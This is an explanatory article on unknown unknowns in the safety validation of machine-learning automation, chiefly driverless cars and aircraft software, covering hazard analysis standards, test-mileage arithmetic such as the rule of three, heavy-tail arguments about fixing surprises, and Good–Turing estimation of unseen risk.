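# Unknown unknowns in the safety validation of machine-learning automation

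## What unknown unknowns are and why safety validation runs into them

In safety engineering, an unknown unknown is a hazardous situation or failure that the people responsible for a system have not identified, so no requirement or test covers it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a 2002 press briefing about Iraq. Safety validation means gathering evidence that a system, such as a driverless car or an automated aircraft, is acceptably safe in real use before it carries passengers. That evidence always concerns particular conditions, such as a failed sensor or a wet road, and engineers cannot plan a test for a situation that no one has thought of.

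The difficulty predates machine learning, which fits a model to examples instead of having a programmer write rules. Machine learning makes it worse, and so does removing the driver or pilot, who used to deal with whatever the designers had missed. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars and commercial aviation, which have the longest records.

### From hazard to test

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes the established safety method. Engineers first list the hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. They estimate the risk of each, combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and devise a safeguard. They then write safety requirements, design the system to satisfy them, and check the result. Verification shows that the system meets its written specification, and validation shows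 that it was the right system to build. Engineers continue to monitor the system after release.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe how this works under ISO 26262, the main car-industry standard for dangerous malfunctions. One of their hazards is a car that follows the vehicle ahead too closely. Engineers turn this hazard into a safety goal (keep a safe distance), refine the goal into functional and then technical requirements, and end with requirements for particular pieces of hardware and software. They then test in the reverse order, from single units of code to the whole vehicle, which is why they draw the process as a V. A safety case links the test results back to the hazards. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

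Safety validation can miss a hazard at the first step, when engineers list the hazards to consider. If no engineer writes down "pedestrian in a mirrored costume", there is no safety goal for it, and so no requirement and no test. Every test can still pass, and the finished safety case shows no gap because it links only items on the list. The safety case must also argue that the list is complete enough, but that argument rests largely on the judgment of the people who wrote the list. Trial operation on real roads may reveal the missing hazard, but only if the situation occurs during the trial. When there are very many kinds of rare event, most will not occur in that time.

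Koopman and Widen observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a system as safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. A later standard, ISO 21448, drops that assumption. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function itself is insufficient, for instance because the specification left something out. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 still assumes developers can find enough of the dangerous scenarios before release.

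The list-based method still has an excellent record. Commercial jets in 2022 had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies equate to taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But they add that the method relies on the system working in environments similar to those its designers considered. They call a public street an open world, meaning one that nobody can fully map or model. New things turn up there even within a vehicle's operational design domain, the road, weather and speed conditions it is designed for.

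### Unknown to whom?

A common grid classifies ignorance by whether an agent has the relevant knowledge and whether it has identified the matter at hand. Madala and Do apply this grid to driverless cars in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*. The grid below gives examples in which the agent is a model that detects pedestrians.

| | Identified | Not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's knowledge | Known known: the model correctly recognises a pedestrian | Unknown known: the model recognises a pedestrian in one camera frame and misses the same person in the next |
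| Outside the agent's knowledge | Known unknown: a monitoring program flags that the model is uncertain about its input | Unknown unknown: a pedestrian wears a type of clothing absent from the training data |

Madala and Do divide everything there is to know into two sets, K (what the agent knows) and N (the rest). K contains direct knowledge and whatever the agent could infer from it. Unknown unknowns lie in N, while unknown knowns are mostly inferences in K that the agent could have drawn but did not. Both affect validation in the same way, because engineers write no requirement for a hazard they overlook, whether or not they could have worked it out. A colleague's question may bring out an unknown known, but discovering an unknown unknown takes outside expertise or the occurrence of the event itself.

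The grid describes what a particular knower knows, and Madala and Do distinguish three knowers: the engineers and analysts, the vehicle as a whole, and each learned model inside it. (For a machine, "knowledge" means what its sensors, training and software allow it to detect and use.) A pedestrian in a reflective costume is an unknown unknown to engineers who have never come across one. Snow in a region where it rarely falls is an unknown unknown to a vehicle with no training for it, even though the engineers know about snow. If the lidar, a laser ranging sensor, detects a pedestrian whom the cameras miss, but the software ranks cameras above lidar, the vehicle has the information and discards it, which makes the pedestrian an unknown known. When a model loses a pedestrian between two frames, the model's failure is an unknown known, but its cause is an unknown unknown to the engineers until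 someone examines the frame.

Conversely, because learned models generalise, a model may respond correctly to an object that no engineer considered, and the engineers' ignorance then does no harm. This is a thought experiment about one imaginary car, without test data, but in practice a review limited to what the engineers have overlooked may well miss the lidar case, because the engineers know about pedestrians.

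### Four problems that people run together

Public argument about driverless cars often depends on the phrase "edge case", which people use for several different things. The Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, distinguishes between rare events, out-of-distribution inputs and new combinations of ordinary things. A fourth problem is a known hazard that causes a failure in an unforeseen way.

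A rare event comes from the same distribution as the training data and is missing only because the sample is too small. Koopman compares it to the Powerball grand prize, which has odds of about one in 292 million, so someone who studies a million tickets will almost certainly not see a winner. An oil patch on a dry road is a similarly rare event in driving. An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the training data. If developers collect data only on sunny days, rain is out of distribution for their car, however common it is, and collecting more data on sunny days will not help. An input can also be out of distribution because it falls between familiar conditions. A model trained on data from dry roads and wet roads may arbitrarily treat a damp road as either.

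Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it unusual. This definition is a good answer to companies that dismiss an incident as a freak event. But Koopman goes on to count every mistake without an equipment defect as an edge case by definition, so calling such a mistake an edge case does not explain it.

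New combinations of familiar things are harder to anticipate. Koopman's main example involves only a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any adequate training set contains. In one version, the pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross if they want to, and then drive on. In the other version, a road worker is holding the pole, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". If the car mistakes the fixed sign for a held one, it will wait indefinitely at an ordinary junction for the sign to turn. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will drive into the roadworks, perhaps against oncoming traffic.

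Even if a detector finds the person, the pole and the sign without error, the vehicle must still determine whether the pole is fixed, and each clue to that is weak. The worker is probably wearing a high-visibility vest. The roadworks may be out of sight round a corner. The foot of the pole may rest on the road surface, the pole may look like the permanent kind, and a map may show a sign there, if the vehicle has a map and the map is right. If each of those five clues is treated as yes-or-no, there are already 32 combinations for one person and one sign. Koopman adds crossing guards who hold a stop paddle out or let it hang, and a student with a stop sign on a T-shirt. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) has a similar, earlier list, which includes stop signs on open gates and on the sides of buses.

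Sometimes a well-known hazard takes a form that nobody expected. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi following a long articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus but ignored the rear half, which the sensors had detected, and the car ran into it. Hitting the vehicle in front must be one of the first hazards an engineer would write down. In another case, a different vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, ordinarily a safety measure, dragging them along underneath. The company tried to present the event as unforeseeable. Koopman and Widen reject this because the car moved off without first locating the person it had just hit. They seem to be right, and the word "unknown" therefore needs care, since a failure can be missing from the analysis either because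 nobody could have imagined it or because nobody tried hard enough.

### What machine learning adds

Unlike a conventional program, a learned one has no written requirements to trace tests back to. Its training data serve as the de facto requirements, as Koopman and Wagner put it in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). If a moderately rare case is missing from the data, it is in effect missing from the requirements too, and no document records the omission.

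Salay and Czarnecki question whether engineers could write a specification for a task like recognising a pedestrian, since rules capture such human categories only in part and people need examples as well. Unlike any set of examples, a specification covers every case of a certain type, possibly infinitely many, including cases nobody has tried. To estimate the effect of not having one, Salay and Czarnecki worked out which of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. They found that 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods would, assuming that engineers can interpret the model's inner workings, which for neural networks they mostly cannot. With a specification but no way to interpret the implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods would apply but only 26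 per cent of the verification methods. These percentages are best read as rough estimates because they depend on the pair's own judgment of which methods apply.

According to the National Academies, formal proof methods do not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing. To draw conclusions about inputs between the tested ones, engineers have to assume that the system responds smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not guarantee this. The National Academies also describe a drone race in which a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Human champions won easily once the track changed slightly, exposing a weakness that had not shown up in the controller's winning laps.

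*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning causes less of the difficulty in safety validation than the literature tends to imply. Koopman had said that machine learning "breaks the Vee"; the paper replies that the open world does so as well. Developers cannot foresee every situation on public roads, so even a car running entirely on hand-written rules would meet unlisted hazards, and some risk, called residual risk, would remain after all safety measures. This is a position paper with no experiment behind it, but its argument on this point is hard to fault. Besides the incomplete list of hazards, which is due to the open world, there is a separate gap due to machine learning. It is hard to predict what the system will do when it meets an unlisted hazard, because engineers cannot work this out from the code.

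### What taking away the driver does

An incomplete list used to matter less because a person sat at the controls. ISO 26262 takes this person into account. Engineers using the standard decide how much rigour a hazard requires based on its severity, how often the situation arises, and its controllability, which is roughly the chance that the driver could still avert the harm. Koopman and Wagner asked what controllability could mean with nobody driving, and suggested that it might be zero or that the scale might need a new class. They doubted that a passenger with an emergency stop button could be relied on, because the passenger might be asleep.

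Koopman and Widen identify four duties that designers had left to drivers: handling situations nobody planned for, keeping the vehicle within its operating limits, fitting in with other people who use the street, and respecting legal and ethical constraints. A pilot is responsible for staying out of extreme weather, but a driverless car has to detect for itself that heavy rain has arrived despite a sunny forecast, and then respond acceptably. The obvious response is to stop, but a stopped car can get in other people's way. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and such interference often comes from a car that has immobilised itself to avoid a crash. Nobody has definitively shown that any of the 74 incidents harmed a person, but a stationary car in front of a fire engine is a hazard that a crash-centred analysis easily leaves out.

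The good record of older systems therefore does not show that their hazard lists were complete. An airliner's list could have omitted hazards that pilots dealt with in flight, perhaps without anyone recording it. Koopman makes a similar point about drivers, who also get through situations they have never seen, partly by knowing how the world works and partly by sensing that something is wrong and slowing down to give themselves time. Robotaxi companies have kept people available for this purpose, as remote assistants who advise or direct a vehicle when it requests help.

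What could stand in for that person, and how much anyone can establish before release, is in dispute among five views:

- Rare hazardous events are so numerous that no feasible amount of testing can reach enough of them.
- Statistical methods can estimate and bound the total risk from events that nobody has yet seen, without naming any of them.
- Systematic engineering can turn unknown hazards into known ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.
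- Safety under surprise depends on people, who can adapt when events go beyond what anyone planned for.
- Learned systems can come to supply that adaptability themselves.

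## The view that testing cannot reach enough of the rare events

Koopman holds this view about driverless cars, and software-reliability researchers argued much the same about aircraft computers in the early 1990s. They do not oppose testing, but they reject the inference that a system is safe because it has been tested for a long time. They argue that any feasible test is too short to demonstrate a very low failure rate, and that fixing the failures it reveals may barely lower that rate.

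### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Suppose a car has a fixed chance p of causing a death in each mile, independently of other miles. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). When a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate after n miles without an event is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

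In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the fleet would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They then dropped the assumption of no deaths and asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its fatality rate accurately, or to show an improvement on human drivers.

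| What the fleet has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, given no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

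Testing requires the most miles when the measure is deaths. Scaling up from crashes to deaths works only if machines have the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as people do, and *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) and companion pieces object that this would have to be shown. The same papers calculate that, with the 2016 death rate as the benchmark, a fleet needs 255 million miles if it has no deaths, 403 million if it has one, and 535 million if it has two. Miles driven before a software change that affects safety generally no longer count.

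RAND's estimate of 12.5 years is now more outdated than its mileage estimate, because 5,000 cars on the same schedule would drive the required miles in three months. But a company with 5,000 cars on the road is normally already running a taxi service, so it collects the evidence after the release that the evidence was supposed to justify, as Waymo did with its crash record.

### The same limit in aircraft software

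Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, had already made this argument about much stricter targets in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see it fail. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years, but a single failure is still too little data for a reliable estimate.

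Engineers repair software when it fails, and the trend of improvement could perhaps support a forecast. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first bug removed and the sixth, roughly a fourfold improvement per bug. For a controller that processes ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target is about 3 × 10^−15 per input. If the fourfold trend continued (a generous assumption from six data points), the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the testing time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The exception is a system that, unlike a flight computer or a car, acts seldom but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a month and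 each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer updates a prior belief on the evidence, to work out how much confidence a perfect test record justifies. If the observer begins in complete ignorance and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). That chance is one half when t equals t₀, so an observer who wants even odds that the system will survive another billion hours must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing. A more favourable prior belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that the system's median life is a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed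 it before the test.

A good engineering record gives only limited support to such a belief. By the same kind of reasoning, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time, so ten successes out of ten still leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote also helps less than one would hope, because an input that causes one team's version to fail tends to be hard for the others too.

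Littlewood and Strigini also reported that, in tests of a command-and-control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are the hardest to find, and fixing them improves reliability the least. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

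Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the basic message with one adjustment. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was now whether the test set-up, including the program that marks each answer right or wrong, could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, which other writers often attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

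That qualification matters for cars. At 25 miles per hour, the US road death rate is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, nearly 300 times the one-in-a-billion hourly failure rate that regulators have required of some critical aircraft equipment. A large fleet can eventually drive 275 million miles, but no development programme can run a flight computer for the three billion hours that the rule of three would require.

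### Finding and fixing surprises one at a time

In practice, developers drive, fix whatever goes wrong and drive again. Koopman, Kane and Black call this "fly-fix-fly", a term from aerospace. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used two invented examples to show that total mileage is not enough to tell whether this method will work. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles, which Koopman equates with about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

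In one example there are 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles, so a surprise of some kind occurs once per million miles. Over the billion miles, the cars should meet each kind about ten times. The chance of missing any particular kind is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, so the testers will almost certainly see all 100. If they fix each one successfully, almost no risk from surprises remains.

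In the other example there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles on average, so the total is again one surprise per million miles. A billion miles of testing is only a hundredth of the average distance between occurrences of any one kind. The testers meet about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, and so discover about 1 per cent of the kinds. They make about ten times as many repairs as the engineers who faced 100 kinds, but repairing everything they found raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

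One formula gives both results. Let pᵢ be the chance per mile of meeting surprise number i on the list of all kinds, known and unknown. The cars fail to meet it in n miles with probability e^(−pᵢn). If they do meet it, and the engineers repair it perfectly, it adds nothing to future risk. If they do not, it still adds pᵢ. The expected rate of surprises after n miles is therefore

R(n) = Σ pᵢ e^(−pᵢn)

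where the sum runs over every kind. With 100,000 kinds at 10^−11 per mile and a billion miles of testing, each exponential is e^−0.01, or 0.99, so the rate falls by 1 per cent.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived this expression for software faults and showed that it has an upper bound. After a long test, common faults contribute little because testers have almost certainly found them, and extremely rare faults contribute little because they seldom occur. A fault contributes most when its rate is exactly 1/n. Its contribution is then 1/(en), so N faults can contribute at most N/(en). With Koopman's 100 kinds of surprise, the average distance between surprises after the billion-mile test is therefore at least 27 million miles, whatever the individual rates. With 100,000 kinds, the guaranteed average is only 27,000 miles,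 which is not useful because it is shorter than the average before the test. Bishop and Bloomfield note that in the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged.

Real hazards are unlikely all to be equally rare. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider faults spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, with the same number in each tenfold band, such as one in a million to one in ten million. The remaining failure rate is then inversely proportional to the length of the test, so ten times the test miles gives ten times the distance between failures. Driving those miles is expensive, but the improvement is much better than Koopman's 1 per cent.

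All of this assumes perfect repairs, which favors the developer. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if engineers need to see each fault d times before they can diagnose it, the ceiling rises by a factor of d. Koopman, Kane and Black add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that passing the old tests after a repair shows only that the car lacks the bugs those tests can find.

However, even if repairs stop lowering the rate of surprises, the rate of deaths may still be tolerable. If one unsafe surprise in a hundred killed somebody, a car that had one such surprise per million miles would kill once per 100 million miles, slightly less often than US drivers did in 2013. So even if the argument is right about repairs, safety still depends heavily on how the car behaves when it meets something new. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* accepts this and concludes that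 cars will need to detect a surprise and remain safe despite it.

### Why rarity starves training and simulation

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity hinders both training the car better and moving the tests into a simulator, either of which a developer might hope would avoid the mileage.

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that improves its performance on a batch of examples. This direction, called the gradient, is an average over the batch. Liu and Feng divide the examples into ordinary driving and critical events, such as crashes and near misses. On average, only the critical events contribute to the safety gradient. The ordinary examples still add noise, because their individual contributions are not zero even though they cancel out in the long run. Liu and Feng prove that if critical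 events make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the gradient is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the developer could set the ordinary examples' contributions to zero. With one critical event in a million examples, the developer needs about a million times as much data for an equally clear signal.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples change the network's parameters as much as critical ones do. Liu and Feng expect this to hold particularly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. It seems doubtful later on, because a network that already drives well on an empty road has little left to learn there, so the factor of a million is probably closer to a worst case than a typical one. Waymo's crash record since 2022 suggests that a learned driver can handle the common causes of crashes despite the curse, which limits how well it handles the uncommon ones.

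Training on the critical events alone would require somebody to pick them out, which is hard. Crashes are not enough, since the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, and much of the recording of a crash may be uneventful driving. If nobody has thought of a hazard and no car has yet met it, there are no examples of it to pick out.

In importance sampling, a simulator stages dangerous situations much more often than they really occur, and the analyst gives each result proportionately less weight so that the estimated crash rate is still correct. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework that uses this technique and can test an entire driving system, including its learned parts.

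Rare events are hard to test for because a traffic scene has many variables, including the weather, the light, the layout of the road and the movements of everyone on it. If each variable has ten possible settings, three variables make 1,000 combinations and twenty make 10^20. According to Liu and Feng, the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests of this kind cover only short episodes with few moving objects. Deep learning handles large numbers of variables well, but it needs many informative examples, and rare events provide too few. Liu and Feng suggest that future systems might reason from ordinary driving to rare events, as people seem to do after less than 100 hours of practice, or that roadside sensors might make dangerous situations less frequent. They regard both as research directions with serious difficulties of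 their own.

Even with a perfect simulator, somebody has to decide what to simulate. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that observing rare events still takes as many road miles as before, although cars with human drivers can collect much of the data. Those cars may help more than they suggest. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so each of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise would happen about 30 times a year on US roads. A single test fleet would hardly ever encounter a given kind, but if a large enough share of the country's cars carried cameras and pooled their recordings, they would capture most kinds.

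Records of human driving have gaps because drivers avoid some situations that a machine would handle badly. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine an automatic emergency brake that works badly in tight bends. If drivers habitually slow down for them, years of data may not reveal the problem.

### Is the tail known to be heavy?

The pessimism about repairs depends on there being a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of very rare kinds of hazard that together carry substantial risk. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on the slide that introduced it in 2018. In a more recent essay on edge cases, Koopman writes that experts expect the tail to be heavy, and that it might be too heavy for developers to train away. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) also warns about heavy tails, because the variety of the open road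 is practically infinite. It defines them as tails where the probabilities are not exponentially bounded. These are all informed expectations, and a count of hazards would be better evidence.

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a dataset of difficult driving situations, reports a search through 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automated filters selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, as possible long-tail driving, and reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the total. Unusual driving is therefore rare, at least by Waymo's criteria. But Koopman's two cars meet surprises equally often and differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are, which these percentages don't measure. The roughly 2,000 miles kept after review could contain 20 kinds of situation, each repeated many times, or nearly as many kinds as miles.

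The evidence on software faults is better. Besides the faults that show up once in 5,000 years, Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites earlier research suggesting that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution. In such a distribution the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve, so the rates can span many orders of magnitude. This makes a heavy tail of driving hazards more plausible, but only by analogy, because a software fault is a mistake in a finite program, while a driving hazard also depends on what other people do in the street.

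A developer could find out more directly, and fairly early, by counting how many surprises are repeats. After 100 million miles without repairs, each of Koopman's cars would have met about 100 surprises. If there are only 100 kinds, about 37 of those surprises would be repeats. If there are 100,000 kinds, there would probably be no repeats. Good–Turing methods use these counts to estimate the risk from events that nobody has yet seen. It can be hard to decide what counts as a repeat, such as whether a child in a dinosaur costume is the same kind of surprise as an adult in a mirrored one. For safety purposes, it makes sense to treat two surprises as the same kind if one repair deals with both.

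### Surprises that strike a whole fleet

The rule of three assumes that each mile is an independent trial. But cars in a fleet run the same software and so have the same defects, and many of them often encounter the same thing at once. Koopman, Kane and Black's examples include clock changes, blizzards, Halloween costumes and coordinated cyberattacks. Koopman adds power cuts, when many robotaxis may need help from remote assistants at once.

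This weakens the reply that bigger fleets can drive the miles faster. A hundred cars take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, a period that includes at least twelve Halloweens. Ten thousand cars cover the same distance in about six and a half weeks, which may include none. The shorter test is therefore much weaker evidence about anything that depends on the season. Similarly, a test in one city is weaker evidence about driving in the weather elsewhere.

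Shared surprises also make learning from failure more dangerous. Fly-fix-fly works tolerably if one car meets a new hazard and engineers make a repair before many others meet it. If a thousand cars meet it on the same evening, engineers have no time for a repair. Koopman, Kane and Black compare this to a "zero-day" attack, in which hackers exploit a flaw before anyone has a fix for it. The formula for R(n) is too optimistic because it ignores this clustering. A hazard that occurs in clusters gives testers fewer separate chances to discover it than its average rate implies.

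### When one repair covers many kinds

Identical software has an advantage too, since a good repair can go to every car in the fleet. A repair may also cover more than the surprise that prompted it. Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise treats them as unrelated, so each repair fixes only one kind. If the kinds instead fall into families, and meeting one member lets engineers repair the whole family, the formula still applies with families in place of kinds. The table shows the result after the same billion miles of testing.

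| Kinds covered by one repair | Number of families | Share of families found | Average miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | over 99.99% | 22 billion |

The bottom row is equivalent to Koopman's example with 100 kinds of surprise. So whether fly-fix-fly works depends more on how many separate repairs are needed than on how many odd things can happen on a road. Increasing the number of kinds of surprise that each repair fixes from 1 to 10 hardly helps, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 nearly eliminates the problem.

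There are reasons to expect rare failures to come in families of some size. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on rain or construction zones. More data on yellow clothing would presumably have helped with both raincoats and work vests. Some novelties need no repair. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a model mistakes an unfamiliar road sign for a different one, but the error is harmless because both signs require a stop. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* is pessimistic about fixing failures one at a time, but it recommends using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations.

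Combinations of ordinary things, such as Koopman's person, pole and stop sign, look less promising, because a repair for one arrangement may be wrong for a similar one. Koopman also reports that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the problem it was aimed at, and guesses that end-to-end learning is partly to blame. Developers using this approach train the driving system as a whole, with less up-front engineering, and may then struggle to work out which new data would correct an unwanted behaviour. The recall histories of driverless cars are the best available evidence on how widely real repairs apply. The table has no row for a repair that covers less than one kind.

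## The view that the risk from unseen events can be estimated and bounded

A driving log provides evidence of how common unseen events are, even though nobody can list them. If almost every type of odd event in the log has occurred many times, the next odd event will probably be of a familiar type, but if most types have occurred only once, there are probably many more that haven't occurred yet. On this view, a safety argument needs the total probability of the unseen types, known as the missing mass, which statisticians can estimate or bound without naming any of them. People who hold the view mostly accept the arithmetic about test mileage. Lorenzo Strigini, who set out the limits of testing with Bev Littlewood in 1993, has since co-written some of the main work on how to learn more from a test.

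### Counting the types seen once

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

Suppose a fleet has logged 50,000 unusual events, and 25 types of event appear in the log exactly once. The estimate is 25/50,000, or 0.05 per cent. About 500 of the next million unusual events should therefore belong to types that are not in the log, but the engineers cannot tell from the estimate what those events will be.

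To see why this works, suppose one event is deleted at random from the log. The chance that the other 49,999 include none of its type is exactly 25/50,000, because only the 25 singletons have no match. The estimate therefore measures how often an event from the same roads would be of a type missing from a log one event shorter. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reviews the theory. For the full log of n events, the one-event difference causes an average error of at most 2/(n + 1), or about 40 per million in the example.

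The same count can be used to estimate the expected rate of surprises after n miles of driving and perfect repairs. In the case against testing, this rate was R(n) = Σ pᵢe^(−pᵢn), which nobody can calculate directly because nobody knows the pᵢ. The expected number of singletons, the kinds met exactly once in n miles, is Σ pᵢn e^(−pᵢn), or n times R(n). Dividing the number of singletons by n therefore estimates R(n), provided that engineers keep logging recurrences of the kinds they have already repaired. After a billion miles, Koopman's car with 100,000 rare kinds of surprise would have about 990 singletons in its log. The estimate would then be one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, which matches R(n) for that car.

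*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) objects that, if the tail is heavy, developers may never be able to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards. The estimate does not solve this problem, but a developer with 990 singletons would at least know from it that fixing surprises one by one was making no real progress.

Koopman's other car, with only 100 kinds of surprise, would probably have no singletons left after a billion miles. The estimate would then be zero, although the true rate is about one per 22 billion miles. Good–Turing is weakest near zero, where safety engineers would most like to use it. Even in the invented log, chance could easily have produced 15 or 35 singletons, giving estimates of 300 or 700 per million. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that, without some assumption about how the rare types are distributed,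 no method can guarantee an arbitrarily small percentage error, however long the log. The errors it establishes are tiny, so it does not show that estimates are bad in practice.

Better formulas improve the estimate a little. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find estimators whose mean squared error was roughly 80 per cent of Good–Turing's. For small samples, where the number of singletons depends largely on chance, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, propose moving the estimate towards 50 per cent, and moving it further when singletons make up more of what the sample covers. In 360 experiments on artificial data and word counts, this made the estimates steadier in small, long-tailed samples. On the invented log, it would raise the figure from 500 per million to between 540 and 610, a more cautious estimate.

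Software testers can use the method with little change. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs, and each new behaviour it provokes counts as a new species. If no error has appeared so far, any input that exposes one must belong to a species not yet seen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the missing mass is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. But a fuzzer can run millions of tests from a source that stays the same, whereas conditions on a street change.

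### Who decides what is new

The estimate depends on how engineers sort events into types. If they decide that 20 of the 25 singletons are variants of types already in the log, the estimate falls from 500 per million to 100, even though the risk on the road is the same. A company that is keen to launch therefore has a reason to classify new events as variants of known types.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, trained a neural network to sort traffic scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They trained it on 9,841 three-second scenarios extracted from highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each scenario gives the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight neighbours.

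To judge whether a set of categories was complete, they used the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. They added an imaginary category with a chosen probability and scaled down the other probabilities so that the total was still one. Then they simulated drawing scenarios at random until every category had come up, including the imaginary one. The table shows how many draws were enough in 95 per cent of the simulations. A dataset of that size should, with 95 per cent confidence, contain every category at least as common as the imaginary one.

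| Probability of the imaginary category | 64 known categories | 128 known categories | 253 known categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
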